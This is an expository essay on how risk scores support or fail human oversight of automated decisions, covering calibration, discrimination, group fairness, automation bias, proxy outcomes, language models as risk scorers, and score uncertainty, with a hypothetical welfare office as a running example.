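# Risk scores as a means of human oversight of automated decisions

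## What a risk score tells the person responsible for a decision

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a stated outcome is for one person or case. A statistical model computes it from recorded information. For example, a bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will default on a loan, and a court's model estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing. Some organisations show the estimate as a probability, such as 0.30. Others convert it into a scale from 1 to 10, or into categories such as low, medium and high. Decisions rarely rest on the score alone. An official, a judge or a doctor reads it before deciding, or reviews a decision that software has already made and can reverse it. This person is called the overseer, and the arrangement is called human oversight.

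Scores of this kind are common. *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores* (Cen, Siderius and colleagues) describes them in lending, bail and hiring. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studies a selective US university where admissions officers see a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. Its review of earlier work includes bail in Kentucky, sentencing in Virginia and the screening of child-protection calls in Allegheny County. Medicine has long used risk scores, and benefit agencies now use them too.

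### The number and the cut-off

Write Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if it occurs and Y = 0 if it does not, and X for everything the model has on record about the case. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, define a risk score R as a number between 0 and 1 that a model f computes from X and that should come as close as possible to the true risk:

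R = f(X) ≈ P(Y = 1 | X)

The right-hand side, "the probability that Y = 1, given X", is the share of cases with recorded details X in which the outcome occurs. Two people with identical records therefore get identical scores, even if one of them has a letter at home that would explain the details in the record.

To turn the risk score R into a yes or no, somebody picks a cut-off τ. The answer is yes if R ≥ τ and no otherwise.

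A hypothetical welfare office must decide whether to suspend payment on each of 1,000 claims that it may have overpaid. Its model gives 700 claims a score of 0.05, 200 a score of 0.30 and 100 a score of 0.70. Suppose for now that the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the actual frequency of overpayment. For example, 30 of every 100 claims with a score of 0.30 are overpaid. The office sets its cut-off at 0.5 and flags every claim at or above it.

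| Risk score | Claims | Overpaid (expected) | Sound (expected) | Flag at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 700 | 35 | 665 | no |
| 0.30 | 200 | 60 | 140 | no |
| 0.70 | 100 | 70 | 30 | yes |
| All | 1,000 | 165 | 835 | 100 flagged |

An official who sees the scores can use simple arithmetic to work out two facts that are missing from a list of the 100 flagged names. First, about 30 of the flagged claims are sound, so suspending all of them would wrongly stop about 30 payments. Second, about 95 of the 165 overpaid claims, more than half, carry no flag, with 35 in the lowest band and 60 in the middle one.

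The office could convey part of the score's information by keeping the flags and printing a notice: "about 30% of flags are wrong, and about 11% of unflagged claims are overpaid." For the 100 flagged claims, the notice is as informative as the score, since they all have the same score of 0.70. The score adds information about the other 900 claims, which look alike without it even though a claim at 0.30 is six times as likely to be overpaid as a claim at 0.05. A model with finer scores would also separate a flagged claim at 0.55 from one at 0.95.

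Even a calibrated score of 0.30 is easy to misread. Cen and colleagues list ways a listener might interpret a 20 percent chance of rain: it will rain for a fifth of the day, it rains on 20 of 100 days with the same conditions, two in ten meteorologists expect rain, it will rain over a fifth of the city, or the rain will have a certain severity. Only the second, a frequency among similar cases, fits the definition. The welfare official could make similar mistakes, taking 0.30 to mean that 30 percent of the payment was excess or that the overpayment was mild.

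The overseer also has to know what Y is. The French family benefits funds, the Caf, run a real counterpart to the invented office, and Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) sets out how it works. The model scores files for the risk of an overpayment that totals at least €600 and has run for at least six months. Its builders fitted it to 12,000 files that staff had checked at random, and 18% of those files had such an overpayment, close to the 16.5% in the table. Inspectors use the score to choose files to check; according to the Caf ethics committee's minutes of November 2025, their software lists files from the highest score down. An earlier version of the model prompted 166,000 checks in 2024, and 7% of them ended in a finding of fraud. So a high score points to a large and lasting overpayment, usually an honest mistake in a declaration. An inspector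 who takes it as a sign of dishonesty has the wrong outcome in mind. (The score is contested on other grounds: fifteen civil-society organisations challenged it before France's highest administrative court in October 2024, according to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale.)

Lee and colleagues studied an admissions score from a model trained on the university's past decisions to predict the probability of *admission*. A score of 10 means that the university tended to admit applicants like this one. The model has no direct evidence about whether the applicant would do well there.

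### The case for showing the score

Petersen and colleagues argue that risk scores communicate uncertainty about the possible outcomes to users, "thus enabling meaningful human oversight and decision-making" of the kind that the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, would require for high-risk systems. The idea is attractive because a score shows how close the call was, which a bare yes conceals. A score of 0.70, for example, implies that three in ten such cases will turn out otherwise.

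But the sentence serves to motivate the paper, which is about how to measure whether a model's scores are equally informative for different groups. Its two case studies, on reoffending among young people in Catalonia and on depression in a national registry of more than 400,000 people, compare scores with recorded outcomes. No judge or doctor used the scores in either study. According to the discussion section, many problems in how people interact with such models remain open even in the "simple" case where they see only a risk. The paper assumes that scores enable oversight, which is reasonable given its purpose, but it shouldn't be cited as evidence that they do.

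*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) proposes that developers estimate and communicate a model's uncertainty in addition to explaining its answers. Most work on making models transparent tries to explain why a model gave a certain answer, but an explanation may leave people unable to judge whether the model is wrong or simply lacks the knowledge for the task. The paper's running example is a model that gives the probability of breast cancer and uses a threshold to sort patients into high and low risk. Doctors who treat all its answers alike will rely on it too much where it is unreliable and too little where it is accurate. If they could see the uncertainty, they could adjust how much they rely on the model accordingly.

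Bhatt and colleagues say the uncertainty must be both well calibrated and well communicated. In 2021 they judged that machine-learning researchers had only just begun to study how uncertainty estimates affect what users do.

The recommendation has since spread further than the evidence for it. In *TechDispatch #2/2025*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, advises that decision systems should provide confidence scores to help people assess how reliable an output is. Confidence scores are closely related to risk scores and easy to confuse with them. In the welfare office, a claim with a risk score of 0.70 gets the answer "overpaid" with 70% confidence. A claim at 0.30 gets the answer "sound", also with 70% confidence, and a claim at 0.05 gets "sound" with 95% confidence.

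*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), an assessment of a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic data, likewise recommends calibrated risk scores in place of yes/no outputs. But it also raises a concern missing from the general argument for risk scores: clinicians need a simple output that they can safely act on in routine care, and extra layers of uncertainty can be harder to use correctly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says, more cautiously than most, that communicating uncertainty, together with other kinds of transparency, "may be" a prerequisite for effective oversight. This is a much weaker claim than calling risk scores a means of oversight, because an official can have the score and still not oversee the decision.

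### Deciding with a score and reviewing a decision

"Oversight" covers two roles, and a risk score is useful in different ways for each. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens if the human does nothing. The role is constitutive if no decision is made without the human, and corrective if the process finishes anyway and the human can only stop or change the result. A judge who reads a risk score before ruling on parole has a constitutive role. So does a clerk who must click "approve" on every case, even if the clerk does so mechanically.

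If a caseworker in the welfare office decides on each suspension, the score is one piece of evidence alongside the claimant's payslips and explanations, and 0.70 is a reason to examine the file closely. Suppose instead that software suspends every claim scoring 0.5 or higher and a supervisor can reinstate payment. The supervisor needs to find the 30 wrong suspensions among the 100, and the score cannot help with this because all 100 claims scored 0.70. If the supervisor's list contains only suspensions, even a careful review of it will not reveal the 95 overpaid claims below the cut-off.

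Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective role, and only for people who have the preparation and the position to reduce risk by intervening. By that definition, the judge is making the decision, and someone else would have to oversee it. Gaube and colleagues similarly separate a task layer from an oversight layer. In their example, a radiologist reads a scan using a haemorrhage-probability score, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and safety officers watch for a decline in the model's performance. The distinction is sound, but the narrow definition would exclude much of what people hope risk scores will do. The studies of bail, sentencing and child protection that Lee and colleagues review all concern people who use a score to make decisions. In the broader sense, an overseer is anyone who works in either layer.

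Often the same person approves individual decisions and monitors the model. A caseworker who must sign off each suspension, for example, may also be the only one able to notice that the model has gone wrong. Baum and Laux regard this as a design problem, because someone who runs a process all day loses the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest an independent overseer at a higher level who looks at patterns across many cases.

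### When oversight is meaningful

The EDPS calls human oversight meaningful when a person is actively involved, not just as a formality, and improves the quality of the system's decisions. It calls oversight effective when that involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, above all by preventing or mitigating harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better and more accountable. The choice between the two definitions matters little, because both require that the person be able to change the outcome and that the changes improve it.

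The second requirement is harder to meet. If a supervisor confirms all 100 suspensions, about 30 remain wrong. Another supervisor might know that 30% are wrong, but not which ones, and reinstate 30 claims at random. On average, 9 of those will be sound and 21 overpaid. That leaves 21 sound claims suspended and puts 21 overpaid claims back in payment, for a total of 42 errors instead of 30. Whether that is worse depends on how the office weighs the two kinds of error. To do better, the supervisor needs information about individual claims that the model does not have.

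### Automation bias

People may also fail to use what they know. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition from earlier research, which distinguishes two errors. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow the system's advice when it is wrong. Officials at the welfare office could make both errors, by leaving the 95 unflagged overpayments alone and suspending the 30 sound claims that were flagged.

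The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured how alerts from prescribing software affected errors. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. Participants missed 28.7% more errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software. They had evidently taken the absence of an alert to mean that there was no error.

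According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people follow bad advice from automated systems because they overlook signs that something is wrong or believe the system's judgement is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts this automation bias. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable for the result. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that it is the only psychological bias named in the EU's AI Act.

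Uncritical reliance on a risk score is hard to detect from outside. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers might follow them that often because the system is excellent or because they have stopped assessing the cases themselves.

Showing a score instead of a flag might weaken the bias or strengthen it, and the definition of a risk score doesn't determine which. An official who sees 0.70 has a reason to open the file, and one who sees 0.30 has a reason to doubt that an unflagged case is free of problems. But a number with two decimals could also look like the product of expertise that a caseworker shouldn't question.

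For the welfare office, then, the claim that scores enable meaningful oversight depends on a good deal more than putting the number on the screen:

- About 30 in 100 of the claims with a score of 0.30 really are overpaid, and this holds for single parents and pensioners as well as for claimants overall.
- The score is reliable for the claimant at hand, and the official can tell when it is not.
- The official understands the display.
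- The official has a sound way to combine the score with what the file and the claimant add.
- Somebody with the standing to do so has justified the risk at which the office suspends payment.
- Officials notice when a score is wrong, and correct it without spoiling the ones that are right.
- Their attention goes to the claims where a second look can change something.
- They have the time to take that look and the authority to disagree.

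## Whether the number is right, and for which groups

The sums in the welfare office's table rested on the assumption that its scores are calibrated. In symbols, for every value r that the model gives out,

P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r

This describes everybody with the score r taken together, and it can be true even when the score is wrong for every group among them. Suppose that 100 of the 200 claims scored 0.30 come from single parents and 100 from pensioners, and that the office has overpaid 45 of the single parents and 15 of the pensioners. In total, it has overpaid 60 of the 200, which matches the score. But an official sees 0.30 on every file, although the risk is 0.45 for the single parents and 0.15 for the pensioners.

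Petersen and colleagues therefore ask for calibration by group, where G is the group a person belongs to:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and every group g

Even this doesn't show how reliable the score is for a particular pensioner, who may differ from the others in ways that no list of groups captures.

### Ranking is a separate matter

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. The welfare office has overpaid 165 of its 1,000 claims, so a model that gives every claim a score of 0.165 is perfectly calibrated. If overpayment rates differ between groups, the model can also be calibrated by group by giving each claim its group's rate, but an official still can't tell from the scores which pensioner's file to open.

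Such a model lacks discriminative ability, meaning it does not rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often shortened to AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, counting a tie as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the welfare office, pairing each of the 165 overpaid claims with each of the 835 sound ones makes 137,775 pairs. The overpaid claim has the higher score in 70% of them and the same score in 25%, so the AUROC is about 0.82.

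A model can also separate sound claims from overpaid ones perfectly and still give misleading probabilities. If it gives 0.49 to every sound claim and 0.51 to every overpaid one, its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 0.5 would sort the claims without error. But an official reading the scores would think each claim was about as likely to be overpaid as not.

Recalibration maps each score to the frequency observed at that score. A developer can use it to correct the numbers without changing AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) stresses that recalibration cannot make a tool better at telling cases apart. This limit is severe when the outcome is rare. Between 2 and 5% of US defendants awaiting trial are arrested again for violence. At those base rates, if a tool separates cases as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool for criminal justice, most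 of the people it labels "high risk" are not arrested again for violence. Calibrated scores would at least make this visible, since the average score of the people labelled "high risk" would be below 0.5.

### Measuring the error

Nobody can observe a probability, only outcomes. To check calibration, an auditor sorts cases into bins of similar scores and compares the average score in each bin with the share of cases that had the outcome. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its number of cases n_b out of n:

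ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | share with the outcome in b − average score in b |

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 means that the scores are off by about five percentage points on average. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.117 for its credit model, above the limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set. The model was consistently off in the low range, where most applications fall. Its errors carry over into the high, moderate or low band that a loan officer sees.

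The ECE comes out higher in small groups even when the scores are equally good. If every claim has a true risk of exactly 0.30, the expected number of overpaid claims in a group of 20 is 6, but by chance the office may find 4 or 9. The average gap between the observed rate and 0.30 is about 8 percentage points in a group of 20 and about 0.8 in a group of 2,000. Because the formula takes absolute values, gaps above and below zero do not cancel, and the ECE counts chance variation as miscalibration. An auditor who used it to compare a small minority with the majority could report that the score is worse for the minority when it is not.

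Petersen and colleagues combine two earlier remedies. The first uses squared gaps and subtracts the amount expected from chance alone. The second uses as many bins as possible, provided that the observed frequencies rise from bin to bin and each bin has at least 10 people. In simulations with known true risks, the combination was less biased and less variable than either remedy alone. They also recommend publishing a confidence interval for each group instead of a single verdict.

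The problem is still easy to reproduce. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated worlds in which the exact probability of every outcome is known. In two of the three worlds, the standard estimate of calibration error across groups was above zero even when calculated from the true probabilities.

Auditors also have to choose which groups to test. They usually check calibration overall or in a few groups fixed in advance, according to *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026). The paper proposes using one sample of data to find "pockets" of similar cases and a separate sample to test them, so that no pocket is tested on the outcomes that drew attention to it. Some pockets hold too few cases for any comparison, and the audit has to report this as a lack of evidence, not as a sign of good calibration.

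### What two real datasets allowed

In their first case study, Petersen and colleagues trained a model to predict whether young people in Catalonia would reoffend within five years. Their data covered 4,652 people who had taken part in an educational programme after a conviction, 34% of whom reoffended. They held back a fifth of the cases, about 930 people, for testing. Overall the model did reasonably well, with an AUROC above 0.7 and a calibration error below 0.05. They also tested it on 41 overlapping groups defined by sex, age, origin and province, leaving out any with fewer than 100 people in the test set. The uncertainty in the small groups was so large that they judged reliable statements about fairness nearly impossible. Most local agencies have no more data than this, so there is reason to doubt a claim that such an agency's score is equally good for everyone.

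The far larger depression registry gave clearer answers. From demographic information alone, a model predicted who had received a diagnosis of major depression that year. Its overall calibration error was below 0.01, though some groups, mostly small ones, fared worse. Discriminative ability varied a good deal, with AUROCs from 0.6 in some groups to 0.75 in others. At 0.6, the model puts four in ten pairs in the wrong order. (The researchers had selected equal numbers of people with and without the diagnosis. The scores are therefore calibrated to a population in which half are depressed, and a clinic would have to rescale them before reading them as risks.)

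These differences affect who gets checked. When a model has little useful information about a group, its calibrated scores for that group stay close to the base rate. Suppose there are 100 claims from employees and 100 from self-employed people, with 30 overpaid in each group. The employees' records are informative, so 40 of their claims score 0.60, of which 24 are overpaid, and 60 score 0.10, of which 6 are overpaid. The self-employed people's records are uninformative, so all 100 of their claims score 0.30. Both sets of scores are calibrated. If inspectors have time for 40 checks and start with the highest scores, they will check only employees, although half of the overpaid claims belong to the self-employed. If they check every claim that scores 0.30 or more, they will check all 100 claims from the self-employed, 70 of which are not overpaid.

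In the depression data, too, groups with higher AUROCs tended to get more extreme scores, so a clinic that offered scarce help to the highest-scoring patients first would reach those groups first. Petersen and colleagues consider one natural standard for a fair ranking, that each group's share of the people selected should match its share of the people who have the outcome. In general, accurate risk scores cannot meet this standard at every cut-off. They suggest that one might show users both a risk score and a separately adjusted ranking, but concede that a second number would create new problems for the people reading it.

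### What a fair score would be

Most measures of algorithmic fairness apply to yes/no decisions, which require a cut-off and some view of how bad each kind of error is. Petersen and colleagues argue that a score should be judged separately from the decision, because the cut-off may be unknown, may change, or may not exist where a human decides. They consider a score fair if it has similar "epistemic value" for every group, meaning that it estimates the true risks about equally well. They conclude that a fair score must have similar calibration and similar discriminative ability across groups.

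This suits an overseer, who needs 0.30 to mean the same thing on every file. One weakness is that the standard only compares groups, so a score that is equally poor for everyone meets it. Making the score worse for the well-served groups would therefore count as progress, though Petersen and colleagues do not recommend that. They expect better data on the groups that the model serves badly to help more than adjusting the algorithm.

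Equal calibration can also conflict with the law. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lender whose model, as the law requires, used neither race nor gender. The lender withheld its risk score, so they rebuilt one from the same inputs and estimated borrowers' race and gender from names and other proxies. The rebuilt score underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. Consistent with this, the lender earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers, against 8.3 to 8.8% for other racial groups, and 9.1% on loans to women, against 8.3% for men. Adding race and gender to the model corrected the calibration for all groups and barely changed the AUROC, which rose from 0.665 to 0.667. But using race and gender this way would be illegal, and it would cut approvals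 of Black applicants by three percentage points. So a score can be less accurate for some groups even when the model leaves out group membership, and calibrating it by group does not necessarily favour the disadvantaged.

### The conflict with equal error rates

Suppose the welfare office's score is calibrated both for single parents and for all other claimants, that there are 500 claims from each group, and that single parents have a higher base rate.

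| | Single parents | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Claims at 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70 | 300, 120 and 80 | 400, 80 and 20 |
| Overpaid | 107 (21.4%) | 58 (11.6%) |
| Sound | 393 | 442 |
| Sound but flagged at 0.5 | 24 (6.1% of sound claims) | 6 (1.4% of sound claims) |
| Overpaid but not flagged | 51 (48% of overpaid claims) | 44 (76% of overpaid claims) |

A flag is equally trustworthy in both groups, since 30% of flags are wrong in each. But among claimants who have been paid correctly, single parents are more than four times as likely as others to lose the payment. ProPublica criticized COMPAS for a similar disparity. As *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) recounts, its journalists found that Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend.

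One proposed remedy is separation, which requires that the scores of people with the same actual outcome have the same distribution in every group. It cannot coexist with calibration by group when base rates differ, unless prediction is perfect. Bayes' rule shows why. The odds that a claim with score r is overpaid equal the base odds in its group multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the score r is among overpaid claims than among sound ones:

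P(Y = 1 | r) / P(Y = 0 | r) = [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)] × [P(r | Y = 1) / P(r | Y = 0)]

Separation makes the likelihood ratio the same in both groups. The base odds are 107 to 393 for single parents and about half that, 58 to 442, for everyone else. If 0.70 were the correct risk for single parents, the same score would mean a risk of about 0.53 for everyone else.

Petersen and colleagues reject separation as a standard for scores for this reason. They also point out that the impossibility is often overstated. It applies to the scores, and a calibrated score can still lead to yes/no decisions with equal error rates. In one of their examples, the two groups have base rates of one third and two thirds, but the model ranks people equally well in both. Each group could then have its own cut-off, chosen so that the error rates match, but two people with the same risk may get different decisions.

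I would not treat the error-rate criterion as a mistake about statistics, and an overseer should not either.

An official can read a score of 0.70 correctly only if the scores are calibrated. A claimant who has done nothing wrong has more reason to care how often the office suspends people like them, which calibration does not limit. Anyone judging the office's decisions needs to know both the calibration and the suspension rate for such claimants. Setting the cut-off involves choosing between the two groups' interests.

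### Right about the wrong thing

All these checks compare scores with recorded outcomes, which may not measure what the overseer cares about. Courts want to know who will offend, but their data show who was arrested. If police patrol one district more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct, and even a score perfectly calibrated for arrest will exaggerate their offending relative to other people's. Return to prison is also an imperfect stand-in for offending, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes.

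The best-documented case is a US healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a proxy for medical need, cited in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026). The algorithm appeared well calibrated for spending across racial groups. But spending reflected need differently by race, and at the same score Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

Past decisions also distort the record. A child-protection office that screens calls needs to know the risk to a child if nobody intervenes. Some families in its files received help, and where the help worked, the files show a good outcome. A model fitted to those files gives similar families low scores, so the office may screen out children it could have helped. Zhang and Coston write the quantity the office needs as E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention, whereas an ordinary model estimates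 E[Y | X]. One remedy is to fit the model only to cases without intervention. This works if the records capture everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of case sometimes went without intervention.

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models apply this remedy when asked to write the code for a risk model. Without a hint, none of the six models they tested in August 2026 did so for child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code didn't fix it. Detailed instructions raised the success rate to 99–100%, so the models' difficulty is in recognising what to predict, and a person still has to check that.

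A score can become inaccurate over time or in a new place because the population differs from the one the model was trained on. If the welfare office simplifies its forms and honest mistakes become rarer, perhaps only 15 in 100 claims scored 0.30 will be overpaid. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) found this problem in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. After recalibration, the model's calibration slope was between 0.90 and 0.98 on data from the original source, where 1 is ideal. On an external dataset the slope was 0.72, which means that high scores were too high and low scores too low. *Predicting the Unpredictable* compared surgical risk calculators on patients having operations for gynaecological cancer. POSSUM, an established calculator, predicted 45.5 deaths, but only 7 patients died. Checking scores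 against recent local outcomes is the only way to find such errors, so an office that stops recording outcomes can no longer find them.

### Language models as scorers

An official can now paste a file into a chatbot and ask for a risk score. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, gave 17 language models descriptions of people from US Census data and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. To get scores, they posed the question as multiple choice and read off the probability the model assigned internally to each answer. They also asked the model to state a probability as a number, which is closer to what an official would do. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a conventional prediction method, on data from 1.5 million people.

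| Model | ECE, multiple choice | AUROC, multiple choice | ECE, stated number | AUROC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, chat version | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat version | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost (no prompt) | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The language models ranked people well without any training on the task, but most of their probabilities were far off. Models tuned to follow instructions gave multiple-choice probabilities too close to 0 or 1, however uncertain the outcome was. Asking the models to state a probability as a number usually helped. Errors also differed by race in some models. In the worst case, Black people got scores 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income.

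*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the multiple-choice method to 31 datasets. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for a small Llama model. Often a model's scores for a task were consistently too high or consistently too low, even though it ranked cases well. A model's success on one task was a poor predictor of its success on another, even within the same dataset.

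Two medical studies from 2026 show the same pattern. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a small model adapted to medicine. It was well calibrated on exam questions, with an ECE between 0.03 and 0.06. For real patients, its average predicted risk of dying in hospital was 31%, but only 2.6% died. Its AUROC was still 0.926, on a par with models trained for the purpose. The diabetes model in *DIASENTINEL* (2026) gave an average raw risk of 21.3%, while the true rate was about 6.0%. Both teams took the probabilities from the model's internal output, so these figures are a poor guide to the numbers a chatbot would state.

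Evidence on other uses of language models is more mixed. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* compared GPT and Gemini models with conventional ones at predicting which students would screen positive for depression. The language models ranked students almost as well but overestimated the risk. GPT's calibration intercept of −0.95 implies that only about 28% of students with a score of 0.50 screened positive. A plain logistic regression was further off. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model tended to overestimate slightly the risk of a complication of brain haemorrhage. It classified patients as "low risk" less often than intensive-care specialists did, so it missed fewer patients who developed the complication but raised more false alarms. For cancer survival,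 *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that calibration depended on the patient cohort. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* found that the wording of the prompt substantially changed predictions of death in intensive care, so two doctors could get different answers about the same patient.

Ren and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may well do better. But good calibration has to be shown for the task at hand, and according to *CURA* (2026), researchers in the vast majority of studies of clinical language models focus on ranking and give little attention to calibration.

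Correcting the average error takes little data. Using 50 patients whose outcomes they knew, Lee, Sha and colleagues cut the ECE for hospital deaths from 0.286 to about 0.03, without changing the ranking. The welfare office could correct its score in the same way by checking 200 claims at random. But a group that makes up a tenth of claimants would contribute only about 20 of those claims, about three of them overpaid, far too few to tell whether the corrected score is right for that group.

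## How reliable the score is for one person

A calibrated score can rest on a lot of evidence or very little. Suppose the welfare office has checked 10,000 past claims with the same recorded details as a new claim, and found that it overpaid 3,000 of them. The new claim gets a score of 0.30. A new claim of a rarer kind also gets 0.30, but the office has only 20 past cases of that kind, 6 of them overpaid.

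Outcome uncertainty is doubt about what will happen, or here about whether the claim is overpaid. The score expresses it, and it is the same for both claims. Score uncertainty is doubt about whether 0.30 is the right probability, and it is much greater for the rarer claim. Statisticians describe it with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. If a share p of n past cases had the outcome, a formula that E. B. Wilson published in 1927 gives the two limits:

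( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

The interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.31 with 10,000 cases, but from about 0.15 to 0.52 with 20. With only 20 cases, the true rate could be half the score or above the office's cut-off of 0.5. An official who sees only "0.30" can't tell whether it is based on 10,000 cases or 20.

Checking more past claims of the same kind reduces score uncertainty but not outcome uncertainty. Even after a million checks, the official would not know whether this claim was one of the 30 in 100.

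### Refitting the model

Developers rarely have thousands of identical past cases to count, so they fit an equation to all their cases together. A different sample would have produced a different equation, and a model is unstable if its scores would change a lot from one sample to the next. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring this instability, for example with the bootstrap. A developer with 500 cases draws 500 at random from them, returning each case before the next draw, so some turn up several times and others not at all. The developer then rebuilds the model from scratch on the new set and scores the same person with it. After 1,000 rounds the person has 1,000 scores, and the middle 95% of them form the interval.

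Riley and colleagues tested how stable individual risk scores are, using data from 40,830 people with heart attacks, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. They built one model on everyone and another on a random 500 people, 35 of whom died, with the same method and the same eight predictors. They refitted each model 10,000 times and compared the results for the same five patients. The model built on 500 people was far less stable. It gave one patient a risk of 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58, which is too wide for a doctor to classify the patient as either low or high risk.

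Some tools print an interval with the score. The CRASH calculator for head injuries gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. Most tools print only one number, and a user can't work out the interval from the published equation alone. Calculating it requires the refitted models, the original data or further statistics from the fitting.

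A cruder method, which requires fresh data, is to calculate an interval for the actual risk of everyone who gets a particular score. When researchers tested a model of breast cancer recurrence this way, the interval for people with a score of 0.20 ran from about 0.25 to 0.45, so it did not contain the score. The interval applies to the whole group at 0.20, so it can't show whether the score is more or less accurate for a patient with unusual characteristics.

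The bootstrap does pick up some of the trouble with unusual people. Scores are less certain for those with rare combinations of characteristics, because few past cases resemble them. In a study of chemotherapy patients that Riley and colleagues describe, the scores of Black patients were more uncertain than those of other groups. But a developer who refits the same kind of model to the same data will miss other sources of doubt:

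- **The choice of model.** A different method, or a different selection of inputs, might give this person another score. Developers can check by training an ensemble, which is a set of different models, and looking at how far their scores spread.
- **Missing information.** The claimant's letter at home is in none of the refitted models. The office could estimate how much such details matter by collecting them for a sample of claims and seeing how the risks change.
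- **Cases from outside the data.** If the government introduces a new benefit, all 1,000 refitted models may agree on a score for it and all be wrong. Riley and colleagues warn that neither the score nor its interval may be reliable if the data do not represent the people the model will score.

An official should therefore read a bootstrap interval as the least doubt to have about a score.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

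Predictive multiplicity occurs when models that perform about equally well give the same person conflicting predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) compares two models of the same artificial data, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89. The models give identical yes/no answers, but one scores a certain case at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. The score a reviewer saw for that case would therefore depend on which model the developer had happened to keep.

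Their main measure is ambiguity. Take the best-fitting model g₀ and call any model g a competitor if its performance is worse by no more than a small tolerance ε. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competitor gives a score that differs from the original by δ or more:

Ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ max over competitors g of | g(xᵢ) − g₀(xᵢ) | ≥ δ ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds for person i and 0 if it does not. To calculate it, Watson-Daniels and colleagues fitted, for each person, the best model that pushed that person's score to a chosen level, such as 0.10 or 0.90, and checked whether the model still performed almost as well overall. They also calculated discrepancy, which is the largest share of scores that would move by δ or more if the developer switched to any single competitor. The results below, for three of their seven datasets, use a tolerance of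 1% and count a score as conflicting if it moves by at least 20 percentage points.

| Outcome predicted | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The ambiguity figures mean that for nearly any patient, somebody could have built a respectable apnoea model that gave that patient a very different score. But replacing the model with any single competitor would change no more than 1.2% of the scores by that much. The competitors were all logistic regressions, a simple and standard type of model, with the same inputs. Allowing other types could increase the disagreement but not reduce it.

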